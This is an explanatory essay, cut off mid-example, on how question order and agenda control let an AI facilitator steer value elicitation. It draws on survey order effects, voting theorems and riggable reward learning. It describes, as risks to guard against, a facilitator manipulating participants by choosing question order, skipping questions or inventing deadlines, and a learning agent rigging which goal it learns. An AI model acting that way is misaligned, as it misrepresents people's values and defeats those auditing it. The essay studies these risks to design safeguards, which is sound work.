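# Protecting AI-assisted value elicitation from steering through the order of questions

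## How the order of questions can decide what people are found to value

Value elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them questions. Pollsters do it, as do organisers of citizens' assemblies and developers who want to know how the public would like an AI system to behave. Value extrapolation tries to work out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. Both need a facilitator to put questions to the participants, and an AI can take that role. It can interview thousands of people at once, follow up on each answer and, in extrapolation, predict answers that nobody has had time to give. The questions or options put to the participants, together with their order, make up the agenda, and whoever decides the agenda is the agenda-setter. Often the AI will be both facilitator and agenda-setter. If the answers depend on the order, it can then influence what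 people are found to value without telling anyone anything false.

The best-known proposal for extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward as a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. For example, a person who goes to fetch a friend orange juice and finds only lemonade brings the lemonade, because the friend would presumably ask for it on learning what was there. The word "coherent" limits the AI to matters on which most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone might want humanity to survive but disagree about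 pizza toppings, in which case the AI would protect humanity and not interfere with the toppings. Yudkowsky does not intend the scheme for the first powerful AI, partly because even "know more" is hard to specify.

Both tasks require someone to choose an order. An interview has to start with some question, and a good interviewer picks the next one based on the last answer, which spares the participant many irrelevant questions. A very large question has to be split into smaller ones before anyone can answer it, and those need an order too. Extrapolation has the same problem, since a person who considers all the arguments will presumably meet some before others. Arbital comes close to this problem when it discusses a person with circular preferences. It suggests that one way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning about circular preferences. But the answer might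 vary "wildly" with how one explains the idea, in which case the entry falls back on simpler methods, such as letting people pick their own toppings.

A procedure is path-dependent if asking the same questions in a different order changes its result. The order may change either how people answer or how a group combines the same answers.

### When order changes a person's answers

The classic demonstration comes from American polling in the early Cold War. Interviewers asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Some respondents got the questions in one order and some in the other. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), a paper on mathematical models of judgement, reports that 36% would admit the Communist reporters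 when that question came first and 73% when it came second, so the order determined whether a majority was in favour. Support for admitting American reporters is usually quoted as 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second.

The 2014 paper dates the experiment to 1950, while Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which discusses a book on survey experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, dates it to 1948. The difference is probably between the year of fieldwork and the year of publication. Schuman and Presser found the effect again when they repeated the experiment some three decades later. Support for admitting Communist reporters was 55% when that question came first and 75% when it came second. The gap was narrower than in the original experiment because Americans had become more tolerant when asked that question first, while their answers after thinking about their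 own reporters had hardly changed.

In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, the survey researcher Tom W. Smith divided the later respondents by whether they would admit Communist reporters. Among those who would, almost everyone wanted American reporters admitted to Russia, whatever the order of the questions. Among those who would not, 40% wanted the Americans admitted if they answered that question first, but only 22% did if they answered the question about Communist reporters first. (The column headings in Smith's table appear to be reversed for this item, but the text and totals make the correct reading clear.) These groups are small, at 40 and 74 people, and not quite comparable, because the order also affected who refused Communist reporters. As a check on the older figures, Smith's counts imply that support for American reporters fell from about 83% to 66% when that question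 came second, a drop similar to the original.

The usual explanation is that people follow a norm of even-handedness. After granting or refusing something to one side, they feel that they should treat the other side the same way. On this account, neither order is neutral, because each makes people apply the norm to a different question. Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures*, looked for this effect and one other in surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries. They found that such effects still occur, under conditions that they try to specify.

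Question order can also affect answers through memory. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* explains that many respondents retrieve only a sample of their beliefs, weighted towards those that come to mind most easily, and that earlier questions affect which ones do. The reporters example showed answers becoming more alike, but they can also move further apart. In *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, respondents who began with the most controversial cases then gave more support to the less controversial ones, presumably because these looked mild by comparison.

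The order of questions can change people's answers without making them inconsistent. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton scored 50% when respondents rated him first and 57% when they rated him second, while Gore scored 68% first and 60% second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was rated first, but only 3 when each was rated second. Yet the share of respondents who gave them different verdicts was nearly the same, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Earlier researchers found roughly the same regularity across 72 datasets. So a facilitator, or anyone auditing one, could check how well people's answers agree with each other and find no sign that the order had affected them.

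Question order does not always affect answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviewed a sizeable number of experiments, many of which found no order effect, even between closely related questions. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) found none among 874 Germans asked about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe. Human pollsters have never been good at predicting which questions will interact, which limits how far they could exploit the effect. An AI that interviews thousands of people could learn this by trial and error, so these mixed results are less reassuring than they seem.

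A deeper difficulty, which Kalton and Schuman also point out, is that researchers have nothing outside the answers to check an opinion against. They can in principle check a factual answer, such as someone's hourly pay, against a payslip. An experiment can show that two question orders give different results without showing which result is right, and some respondents may have had no settled opinion.

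Replacing the person with a model of the person, as extrapolation might, does not obviously help. Kang cites work in which language models took personality tests and their answers changed with question order, more for some models than for others. Kang's own pilot put pairs of yes-or-no questions to a small open model, Qwen3-4B. When the model judged directly, without playing a survey respondent, its answers to 17 of 18 pairs were nearly deterministic, with almost none of the spread of a human population. Swapping the labels on the answer options also changed several of the results. The pilot tested a model as a respondent, so it provides little evidence about how well a model could steer people as a facilitator. But it does give some reason for caution about using simulated answers to study how question order affects people's answers.

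### When order changes a group's decision

Order can decide the result even if everyone has firm values and answers each question the same way no matter when it is asked, because the group still has to combine the answers somehow.

Three participants are choosing among options A, B and C. Kim ranks them A, B, C. Lee ranks them B, C, A. Sam ranks them C, A, B. Kim and Sam both prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Kim and Lee both prefer B to C, so B beats C. Lee and Sam both prefer C to A, so C beats A. This pattern is a majority cycle, in which the majority's preferences form a circle even though each participant's are consistent. If the facilitator holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, there are three possible agendas.

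| First vote | Winner | Option introduced last | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A | A |
| A against C | C | B | B |
| A against B | A | C | C |

In a cycle, the option introduced last always wins, because the rival that survives the first vote is the only one of the two it can beat. An agenda-setter who wants A can therefore get it by introducing A last, without anyone lying or changing their mind.

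The same thing can happen with one person whose preferences are circular. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If a waiter asks this customer to choose between any two of these toppings, and then between the chosen one and the third, the customer will always end up with the third.

The trick depends on the cycle, because an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote (a Condorcet winner) wins under this procedure whatever its place on the agenda. The best-known result on how common cycles are is a theorem that Richard McKelvey published in 1976. It covers options that differ along at least two dimensions, such as how much an AI should disclose and how far it should defer to its user. Each voter has a favourite point in this space and prefers options closer to it. In this setting,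 one point rarely beats all the others. McKelvey showed that when none does, an agenda-setter can lead the voters from any starting point to any other through a series of majority votes.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a series of majority votes leads a group to an option that every voter likes less than the one they started with. There are four options, w, x, y and z. The group starts at z, and the agenda-setter's favourite is w. The agenda-setter first proposes y, which a majority prefers to z, then x, which beats y, and finally w, which beats x. But under the three rankings the paper gives for this case, every voter prefers z to w.

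McKelvey's result assumes that voters treat each vote as if it were the last. This is a strong assumption about legislators, who learn from experience, but a weaker one about participants in an elicitation, who may have no idea what the next question is. The agenda-setter also needs to know roughly how people will vote. This is often the practical obstacle in politics, but it is much less of one for a facilitator that has just spent an hour asking each participant what they value. Even voters who look ahead are only partly protected. Looking ahead restrains an agenda-setter who must commit to a sequence of proposals, but Ali and colleagues prove that in many settings an agenda-setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote still gets her favourite outcome, given enough rounds.

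In 1977, Michael Levine and Charles Plott reported how they had set the agenda for a large flying club that was meeting to decide the size and make-up of its fleet. They arranged the sequence of votes to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so they then ran experiments with laboratory committees, published in 1978, in which the agenda again influenced the decisions.

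### What else a facilitator controls

Order is one of several things that a facilitator may control, and it is not always the most powerful.

- The order in which questions or options come up.
- The choice of questions. When American crime surveyors added a set of attitude questions about crime before their usual items, Kalton and Schuman report, respondents went on to mention about 20% more personal crimes against them.
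- The wording. In a 1940 test that Effortmark describes, 54% of Americans would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75% would not "allow" them. In the assisted-dying experiment, too, wording moved answers more than order did.
- The information supplied. The facilitator may decide which facts and arguments a participant hears before answering. This control is greatest in extrapolation, where supplying information is the whole point.
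- The stopping point. Kalton and Schuman describe a survey that asked families whether their income was above a given figure. One version began at $5,000 and went up until the respondent said no; 37.5% of families came out at $15,000 or more. Another began at $25,000 and went down until the respondent said yes, and the share was 63.7%.

The income example is a useful warning because it shows the order of questions and the stopping rule working together, and because a question about income, unlike one about values, has a true answer.

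The proposed safeguards against steering through the agenda address the order of questions and, in part, the choice of questions. One option is to fix the order before anyone answers, or to draw it by lot. Others are to run the same elicitation under several orders and compare the results, or to hand the agenda to an independent party. When a large question has to be split into parts, the facilitator can publish the rule for splitting it, which limits both the choice of questions and their order. Steering through wording, information or the choice of when to stop mostly needs other remedies.

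The evidence for these safeguards comes from survey experiments on how question order affects people's answers, voting theorems about idealised voters, and Kang's pilot, which studied a model answering questions. None of this work tests a complete protocol, in which an AI facilitator questions real participants under one or more of the safeguards and researchers measure how far the facilitator can still steer the outcome.

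## What it means for a procedure to be robust to order

A procedure is order-robust if the agenda-setter cannot change its result, or cannot change it on average, by choosing the order of the questions. This can be because every order gives the same result, or because the AI has no say in the order, even if the order matters a great deal. Research on group decisions has produced exact conditions for when order matters, and research on AI has produced definitions of what it means for a learner to influence its own findings.

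### Deciding one statement at a time

In the working paper *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), the philosopher Christian List describes a model in which order can matter even though nobody's opinions change. (The 2004 journal version has the same title and the same three main results.) An agent, either a person or a group, has to decide which of several logically connected statements to accept. It starts with an initial disposition on each statement, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that statement alone. It then takes the statements one at a time, in an order List calls the decision-path.

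At each step the agent compares the new statement with those it has already accepted. If the accepted statements imply neither the new statement nor its negation, the agent follows its initial disposition. If they imply one of the two, the agent accepts that one, whatever its initial disposition. This is the priority-to-the-past rule. Courts that follow precedent behave roughly like this, as do governments that would lose credibility by going back on a commitment. The outcome is the set of statements the agent has accepted by the end. It never contains a contradiction, because the agent never accepts a statement that conflicts with those it has already accepted.

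List calls the process weakly path-dependent if two orders lead to different outcomes, and strongly path-dependent if the agent accepts some statement under one order and its negation under another.

### An example with three statements

A person is inclined to accept each of these statements when considering it alone:

- Principle: causing avoidable suffering is wrong.
- Fact: eating meat causes avoidable suffering.
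- Permission: eating meat is not wrong.

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so accepting two commits the person to rejecting the third. There are six possible orders.

| Order of the statements | Conclusion on reaching the last one |
|---|---|
| Principle, fact, permission | Eating meat is wrong |
| Fact, principle, permission | Eating meat is wrong |
| Principle, permission, fact | Eating meat does not cause avoidable suffering |
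| Permission, principle, fact | Eating meat does not cause avoidable suffering |
| Fact, permission, principle | Causing avoidable suffering is not always wrong |
| Permission, fact, principle | Causing avoidable suffering is not always wrong |

In the top row, the principle comes first, so the person follows their inclination and accepts it. The principle alone implies nothing about the effects of eating meat, so the person also follows their inclination on the fact and accepts it. Together, the principle and the fact imply that eating meat is wrong, so the person gives up the permission. The other rows work the same way. Accepted statements settle another only after the person has accepted two, so the person always gives up whichever statement comes last. A facilitator that knows these inclinations can therefore choose which of the three the person will give up.

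In two of the six orders, the person changes a belief about the world to fit their values, which may seem unrealistic. Gold and List (2004), who apply the model to individuals in *Framing as Path Dependence*, treat whether people do this as an empirical question and see no reason to rule it out. Even if nobody did, the problem would remain, because when the fact is settled first, the order of the other two statements still determines whether the person gives up the principle or the permission.

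The problem also arises under an alternative rule that Gold and List mention, in which the agent keeps its disposition on the new statement and revises something it accepted earlier. The person in the example would then always keep the last statement and give up one of the others, so the facilitator would save its favourite statement for the end.

### When order matters for one person

List proves that a process is strongly path-dependent if and only if the agent's initial dispositions violate strong consistency. Dispositions are strongly consistent if everything the agent is inclined to accept could be true at once. This condition is stricter than never accepting a statement together with its direct negation. The person in the example meets that weaker condition, since they have no inclination to accept "eating meat is wrong", but their dispositions are still not strongly consistent. Gold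 and List call this kind of conflict an implicit inconsistency, because it becomes apparent only when someone works out what the statements imply together.

Strong consistency prevents different question orders from producing contradictory outcomes, but the outcomes can still differ. Suppose that someone else accepts the principle and the fact but has no view on whether eating meat is wrong. If the facilitator asks about meat last, this person concludes that eating it is wrong. If it asks about meat first, the person gives no verdict, then accepts the other two statements, and the process ends without a conclusion about meat. The person's dispositions do not conflict, but they lack deductive closure, which means being inclined to accept everything that follows from the other things one is inclined to accept. List proves that, for an agent with strongly consistent dispositions, weak path-dependence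 occurs exactly when deductive closure fails.

So order makes no difference for someone who has no hidden conflicts and has already drawn every relevant conclusion. Few people are likely to meet this condition on the matters value elicitation covers. Gold and List point out that finding every implicit inconsistency would mean working out what follows from every combination of statements one is inclined to accept. They also cite evidence that some people stick to inconsistent choices even after being shown the inconsistency.

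A hidden conflict makes steering possible, but the facilitator must also get the person to consider the statements in the right order. Gold and List treat this as a separate, empirical condition for an effect to occur. They illustrate it with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that talk of saving lives leads people to think first that it is not worth the risk of saving nobody, while talk of deaths leads them to think first that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death.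 If so, wording can change the order in which someone considers the statements even when the order of the questions stays the same.

The Cold War experiment on reporters also fits the model if we treat the norm of even-handedness as a statement that people have already accepted. Their answer to the first question then determines their answer to the second, whatever they were disposed to say. The model does not cover memory or contrast effects, in which an earlier question changes the disposition itself, and even perfectly consistent people could be subject to these.

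### When groups cannot avoid it

A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent, as in a majority cycle. Suppose Kim, Lee and Sam now vote on the three statements about meat.

| | Principle | Fact | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lee | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Sam | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

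Each of them rejects one statement and so avoids the conflict, but each statement still has a two-thirds majority. If the group votes on one statement at a time and stands by its earlier decisions, it behaves exactly like the inconsistent person, and the six orders lead to the same three conclusions.

Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve this in general. List considers groups that decide each statement by applying one fixed rule to the members' votes on it. The statements include at least two separate claims and the claim that both are true. He proves that no such rule can guarantee a result independent of order while also allowing members to hold any consistent set of views, giving them equal weight and reaching a verdict on every statement. Under any rule that meets the other three conditions, order matters for some combinations of views, though not necessarily all,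 and the theorem does not show how often those combinations occur in practice.

*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a sharper condition for majority voting. With three or more voters, order never affects the result, whatever the voters' views, only if every inconsistent set of statements contains two that contradict each other. The statements about meat fail this condition because any two of them are consistent but all three together are not. The three majority preferences in a majority cycle fail it for the same reason.

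The order can even lead a group to a decision that all its members oppose. In an example that List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three members of a government vote separately on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and on whether to raise taxes. They agree that they can afford two of the spending increases without higher taxes, but not all three. Each member wants a different pair of increases, so each increase has two votes out of three, and nobody wants higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to reject the increase for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three increases and have to raise taxes, though all three members oppose it.

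Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, prove that majority voting can override a unanimous view, for some order and some set of views, exactly when the agenda contains four or more statements that conflict only when taken together. A vote on the three statements about meat could therefore never do this. But many common tasks meet the condition, including ranking four or more options.

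Path-dependence also gives participants a reason to misreport their views, even if nobody can change the order. Suppose the government votes on taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order. One member wants more money for both health care and defence but cares most about defence. By voting against the health care increase, this member defeats it and leaves money for defence, which then passes. List proves that nobody can gain by misreporting if all orders give the same result, provided that extra votes for a statement never count against it.

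Groups can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its requirements, but each option has a drawback. If a statement needs unanimous support, order no longer matters, but the group reaches no verdict whenever one member dissents. A lower threshold can still prevent contradictory outcomes, but for the three statements about meat it would have to be more than two-thirds. Each statement has exactly two-thirds support, so Kim, Lee and Sam would accept none of them. Letting one member decide everything also works, but the others then have no say.

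List finds more promise in cases where the members' views line up. Suppose the members can stand in a row, for example from most liberal to most conservative, so that for every statement the supporters are all on one side and the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the order of questions stops mattering. But whether views line up this way depends on the participants, and a facilitator cannot assume it before hearing their answers.

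### When an AI can influence what it learns

List's theorems concern whether different orders could give different results. They do not distinguish an order picked by a scheming facilitator from an accidental one. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make that distinction in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an AI that is still learning its goal while it acts on what it has learned so far. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores each possible course of events, and the AI tries to get the highest score. If its actions affect which reward function it learns, it has an incentive to learn one that is easy to satisfy. For a facilitator, those actions would include choosing the next question.

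Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who is deciding between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, and the child scores 10 for learning to be a banker but 1 for learning to be a doctor. Whether the child can influence the result depends on how the parents are likely to answer. The paper considers three possibilities.

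| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

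A learning process is riggable if the learner can shift the expected result by choosing what to do. In the bottom row, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and will ask the mother because that scores 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would now be better for both a banker and a doctor.

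A process is unriggable if the expected result is the same whatever the learner does. In the top two rows, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child expects a score of 5.5 whichever parent it asks. A process meets the stricter condition of being uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts outside the learner's control. When the parents agree, the answer is already fixed, and the child learns it by asking either of them.

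The middle row fails the stricter condition because the parents sometimes disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking is just a way to discover the right career, then the child would learn from her that banking is right in this situation and from him that medicine is. Both cannot be certain, so the career the child learns depends partly on whom the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one on average, given a wide enough range of possible worlds. But the match can be artificial. In this example, it requires that when both parents favour banking, the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half of the doctor's.

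The child's procedure is the same in every row, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ. Similarly, a facilitator that starts out knowing nothing about the participants may be unable to steer them on average, whatever order it picks. Once it has learned to predict their answers, it can pick the result by choosing the order. An adaptive agenda, in which the facilitator chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers, lets it learn to predict the participants and use those predictions to choose the remaining questions.

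### Why an unbiased average is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what can go wrong with an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals so that, whichever side it plays, its goal is for its opponent to win. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

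The average shows how often each goal comes up, but not whether it comes up in the right cases. Elicitation could have a similar problem. Suppose half the participants put privacy before convenience and the other half do the opposite. A facilitator that reversed every answer would misrepresent every participant but leave the totals unchanged, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would not notice.

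### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose making a process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if the AI had followed some default behaviour. They imagine telling an AI to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write its own and put it in. If the AI is instead told to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, tampering is pointless, because a message the AI writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

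In 2020 the researchers tested the idea on simulated agents in a four-by-three grid. The father was one step from the starting square and the mother was two steps away in the opposite direction. Money on one side was worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope on another was worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent weighted the two careers equally until it asked a parent, then adopted the career that first parent named. A counterfactual agent pursued whichever career the mother would name if asked, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

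| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Score it expected | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

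When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent had enough information to work out the answer. It avoided asking because a definite answer would have left it with the less rewarding career. A facilitator with a stake in the result might skip a question for the same reason.

These were toy experiments, and the scoring favoured the counterfactual agent because that agent aimed at the same standard used to judge correctness. The results show how an ordinary agent can miss a given standard, but not how to find the right one. A facilitator that used this remedy would aim at what participants would have said under a default order. Someone would have to choose that order, and in the meat example each choice would build in one of the three conclusions. The facilitator would also have to predict answers to an interview that never took place.

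Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Their definitions are easiest to apply when people's values don't change while the AI studies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, partly under the AI's influence. Each either tends to cause undesirable influence or makes the AI too risk-averse.

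### Three standards of robustness

The strictest standard is that every order of questions gives the same result. An agenda-setter then has nothing to gain from choosing the order, whatever their motive or knowledge. List's theorems show how much this standard demands of individuals, and that groups can guarantee it only by giving up something else. Meeting the standard is not enough to make a procedure good, because a procedure that ignored the participants and always reported that eating meat is wrong would also meet it.

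A weaker standard, which is the idea behind unriggable learning, is that the AI cannot influence the result on average. This standard still allows the reversal in the chess example. Whether a procedure meets it also depends on what the AI knows, so designers who underestimate the AI's ability to predict people may wrongly believe they have met it.

Uninfluenceable learning corresponds to a standard under which the AI has no influence on the result, although chance may still decide it. The AI therefore cannot influence the average result either, but different orders may still give different results. In the earlier example, the child's mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor". If somebody else tosses a coin to decide which parent the child must ask, the riggable process becomes uninfluenceable, because the career now depends on the parents' opinions and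 the coin, and the child controls neither.

The same reasoning applies to the questions about meat if somebody outside the AI's control rolls a die to pick one of the six orders. The conclusion then depends on the person's inclinations and the die, and the AI can't influence it unless it controls something else that affects the answers, such as the wording. But each of the three conclusions follows from two of the six orders, so each has a one in three chance. If two people with identical inclinations each get their own roll, they have a two in three chance of reaching different conclusions, as does one person who goes through the interview twice with no memory of the first time. Rolling a die prevents the AI from choosing the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is what the person values.

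## Fixing the order before any answer is given

The simplest safeguard is to make the facilitator commit to a complete order of questions before it sees any answers. This rules out an adaptive agenda. Compliance is also easy to check, because anyone with a copy of the list can compare it with the transcripts. But in the simplest version of the safeguard, the facilitator still writes the list, so it could choose an order that steers the answers.

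### The same vote with a fixed and an adaptive agenda

The earlier example, in which a group moves from z to w although every voter prefers z, also shows what a fixed agenda changes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of their 2022 paper, gives three voters and an agenda-setter these rankings.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
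|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Agenda-setter | w | x | y | z |

The group starts with z as the standing option. In each round the agenda-setter, who has no vote, proposes another option, and the voters choose between it and the standing one. The winner becomes the standing option for the next round, and the winner of the last round is the result. As before, y beats z, x beats y and w beats x in head-to-head votes. In addition, z beats x and y beats w.

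If the voters treat each vote as if it were the last, the agenda-setter can fix the list y, x, w in advance and still get w.

Now suppose the voters know the list and each other's rankings, and look ahead. The same list would get her only y. In the second round, the voters see that accepting x would lead to w in the third, and since two of them prefer y to w, they reject x. Her best fixed list is x and then y. If the voters reject x, y will beat z in the second round, and if they accept it, x will beat y. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, which x wins, even though a majority prefers z to x. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that, under these rules, she can reach only options that beat the starting point or beat something that beats it. Only y beats z, and w does not beat y, so no fixed list gets her w.

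Finally, suppose that the voters look ahead but the agenda-setter may choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In each of three rounds, she proposes her favourite among the options that beat the standing one. If the voters accept y in the first round, she will move them to x and then to w. If they reject it, she will use the remaining two rounds to move them from z to y and then to x. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and x, as are the second and third, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. So in the first round, voter 1 votes to replace z, their favourite, with y, their least favourite. Voter 3 does the same in the second round, giving up y for x. The group still ends up with w, even though neither voter makes a mistake.

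| Voters | Agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not look ahead | Fixed | w |
| Look ahead | Fixed | x |
| Look ahead | Adaptive | w |

Fixing the agenda helps here only if the voters look ahead, which is a lot to ask of participants in an elicitation. The facilitator could show them the list, but they would also need to know each other's rankings, which the elicitation is supposed to find out. The top row is therefore the realistic one for most participants. In that case, a fixed list stops the facilitator from correcting a wrong guess about how people will vote, but makes no difference if its guesses were right.

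### When an adaptive agenda gives complete control

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every option except the agenda-setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. The four options meet this condition, since y improves on z, x on y, and w on x. Their main theorem is that an agenda-setter with an adaptive agenda always gets her favourite, whatever the starting point, if and only if the choice is manipulable. They assume that the set of options is finite, that nobody's ranking has ties, and that the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options. They also assume that voters look ahead and that the agenda-setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

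The condition almost always holds when options differ along three or more dimensions and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. It usually fails along a single dimension, because once an option lies between the agenda-setter's ideal and the middle voter's, no alternative is better for both the agenda-setter and a majority. An agenda-setter can therefore gain by combining issues, so a facilitator that asks people to choose among packages covering disclosure, deference and caution would have more room to steer than one that settles each issue separately. For a short list of distinct options, the condition may or may not hold.

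The best argument for a fixed agenda comes from groups whose members nearly agree. Ali and colleagues show that, with three or more dimensions, an agenda-setter who can adapt the agenda as voting proceeds can generally lead far-sighted voters to her own ideal, even if the voters' ideals are all close together and hers is far away. With a fixed agenda, she can move them only a short distance from where they started, and that distance shrinks to zero as the voters' ideals converge.

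These results assume that the agenda-setter already knows what the voters want. An adaptive agenda can also help her find out. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies an agenda-setter who keeps making proposals until the voters accept one. Each voter has private information that bears on what they want. If that information is equally precise for all of them, she can do as well as if she had known everything, at least in the limit of very patient players and very precise information. She would lose this chance to learn if she committed to a single proposal.

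### Why a deadline helps the agenda-setter

In the example with an adaptive agenda, voters 1 and 3 accept w because they would otherwise get x, which they both like less. This threat works only because there is a last round, after which nobody can replace x.

Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) studied an agenda-setter who can keep making proposals indefinitely. Ali and colleagues apply this to the same four options. The process now ends only when the agenda-setter proposes the standing option or the voters reject a proposal. If x becomes the standing option, she will propose w, and it will pass. Once y stands, the voters reject x, because accepting it would lead to w and a majority prefers y to w. Starting from z, she can get y but nothing better for her. In general, an adaptive agenda-setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well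 with one round as with no limit.

This suggests letting participants reopen a result instead of closing the process on a set date. But the limit on the agenda-setter's power again depends on voters looking ahead, and those who did not would still accept y, x and w in turn. An elicitation also has to produce an answer eventually, and if the deadline becomes known early enough, the agenda-setter regains her power. Ali and colleagues note that she may even benefit from inventing a deadline, so a facilitator that announces that time is running out deserves some suspicion.

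### How a commitment can backfire

A fixed agenda sometimes gives the agenda-setter more than an adaptive one does. In a second example from Ali and colleagues, her ranking is the same, but the majority preferences are different. Majorities still prefer y to z and z to w, but majorities now also prefer w to y, and x to both w and z.

With an adaptive agenda, far-sighted voters end up with x. They know that if z still stands in the last round, the agenda setter will propose x, her favourite among the options that can beat z, so they can reject anything that would lead to w. With a fixed agenda, she lists w and then y, and leaves out x. Rejecting w would now lead to y, and most voters prefer w to y, so they accept w. For the same reason, w beats y in the second round, and she gets her favourite option. The fixed list commits her to never offering x, a promise she would otherwise break.

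Designers can block this trick by requiring the list to include every option under consideration. If x also beats y, as it did in the first example, x is a Condorcet winner and will win wherever it appears on the list, even when voters look ahead. Requiring every option works when there are only a handful, but people might value a huge range of things, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

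The effect of fixing the order also depends on how votes are combined. Suppose the first proposal to pass is final, and the agenda-setter fixes the list w, x, y for the original three voters. If they reject w, they will then accept x, because rejecting x as well would lead to y. Most of them prefer w to x, so they accept w at once. Under this rule, a fixed agenda gives her everything an adaptive one would. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* notes that theorists had mostly studied agendas in which each winner meets the next proposal, and that the order has more influence, even on strategic voters, once other common parliamentary agendas are possible.

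A facilitator's offer to commit to a fixed order is not evidence of good faith, because a facilitator that can predict how participants will respond could offer a fixed order when that helps it and request a flexible one when it does not. The designers should decide whether the order is fixed before the facilitator has information about who will take part.

### A fixed order can still change people's answers

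The voters in these examples have rankings that don't change. If earlier options also affect how people judge later ones, the order of a fixed list can steer the result even in a single round of voting.

In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) study approval voting, in which people may approve several options and the one with the most approvals wins. Each voter in their model has a ranking and a cut-off that separates acceptable from unacceptable options. The voter sees the options one at a time and cannot go back. The best option so far serves as an anchor, so the voter approves a new one only if it is acceptable and better than everything already seen. A voter who sees their favourite first will approve nothing else, while one who sees the options from worst to best will approve every acceptable one.

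In their example, five voters consider two neighbourhood projects, a and b, and find both acceptable. Two prefer a and three prefer b.

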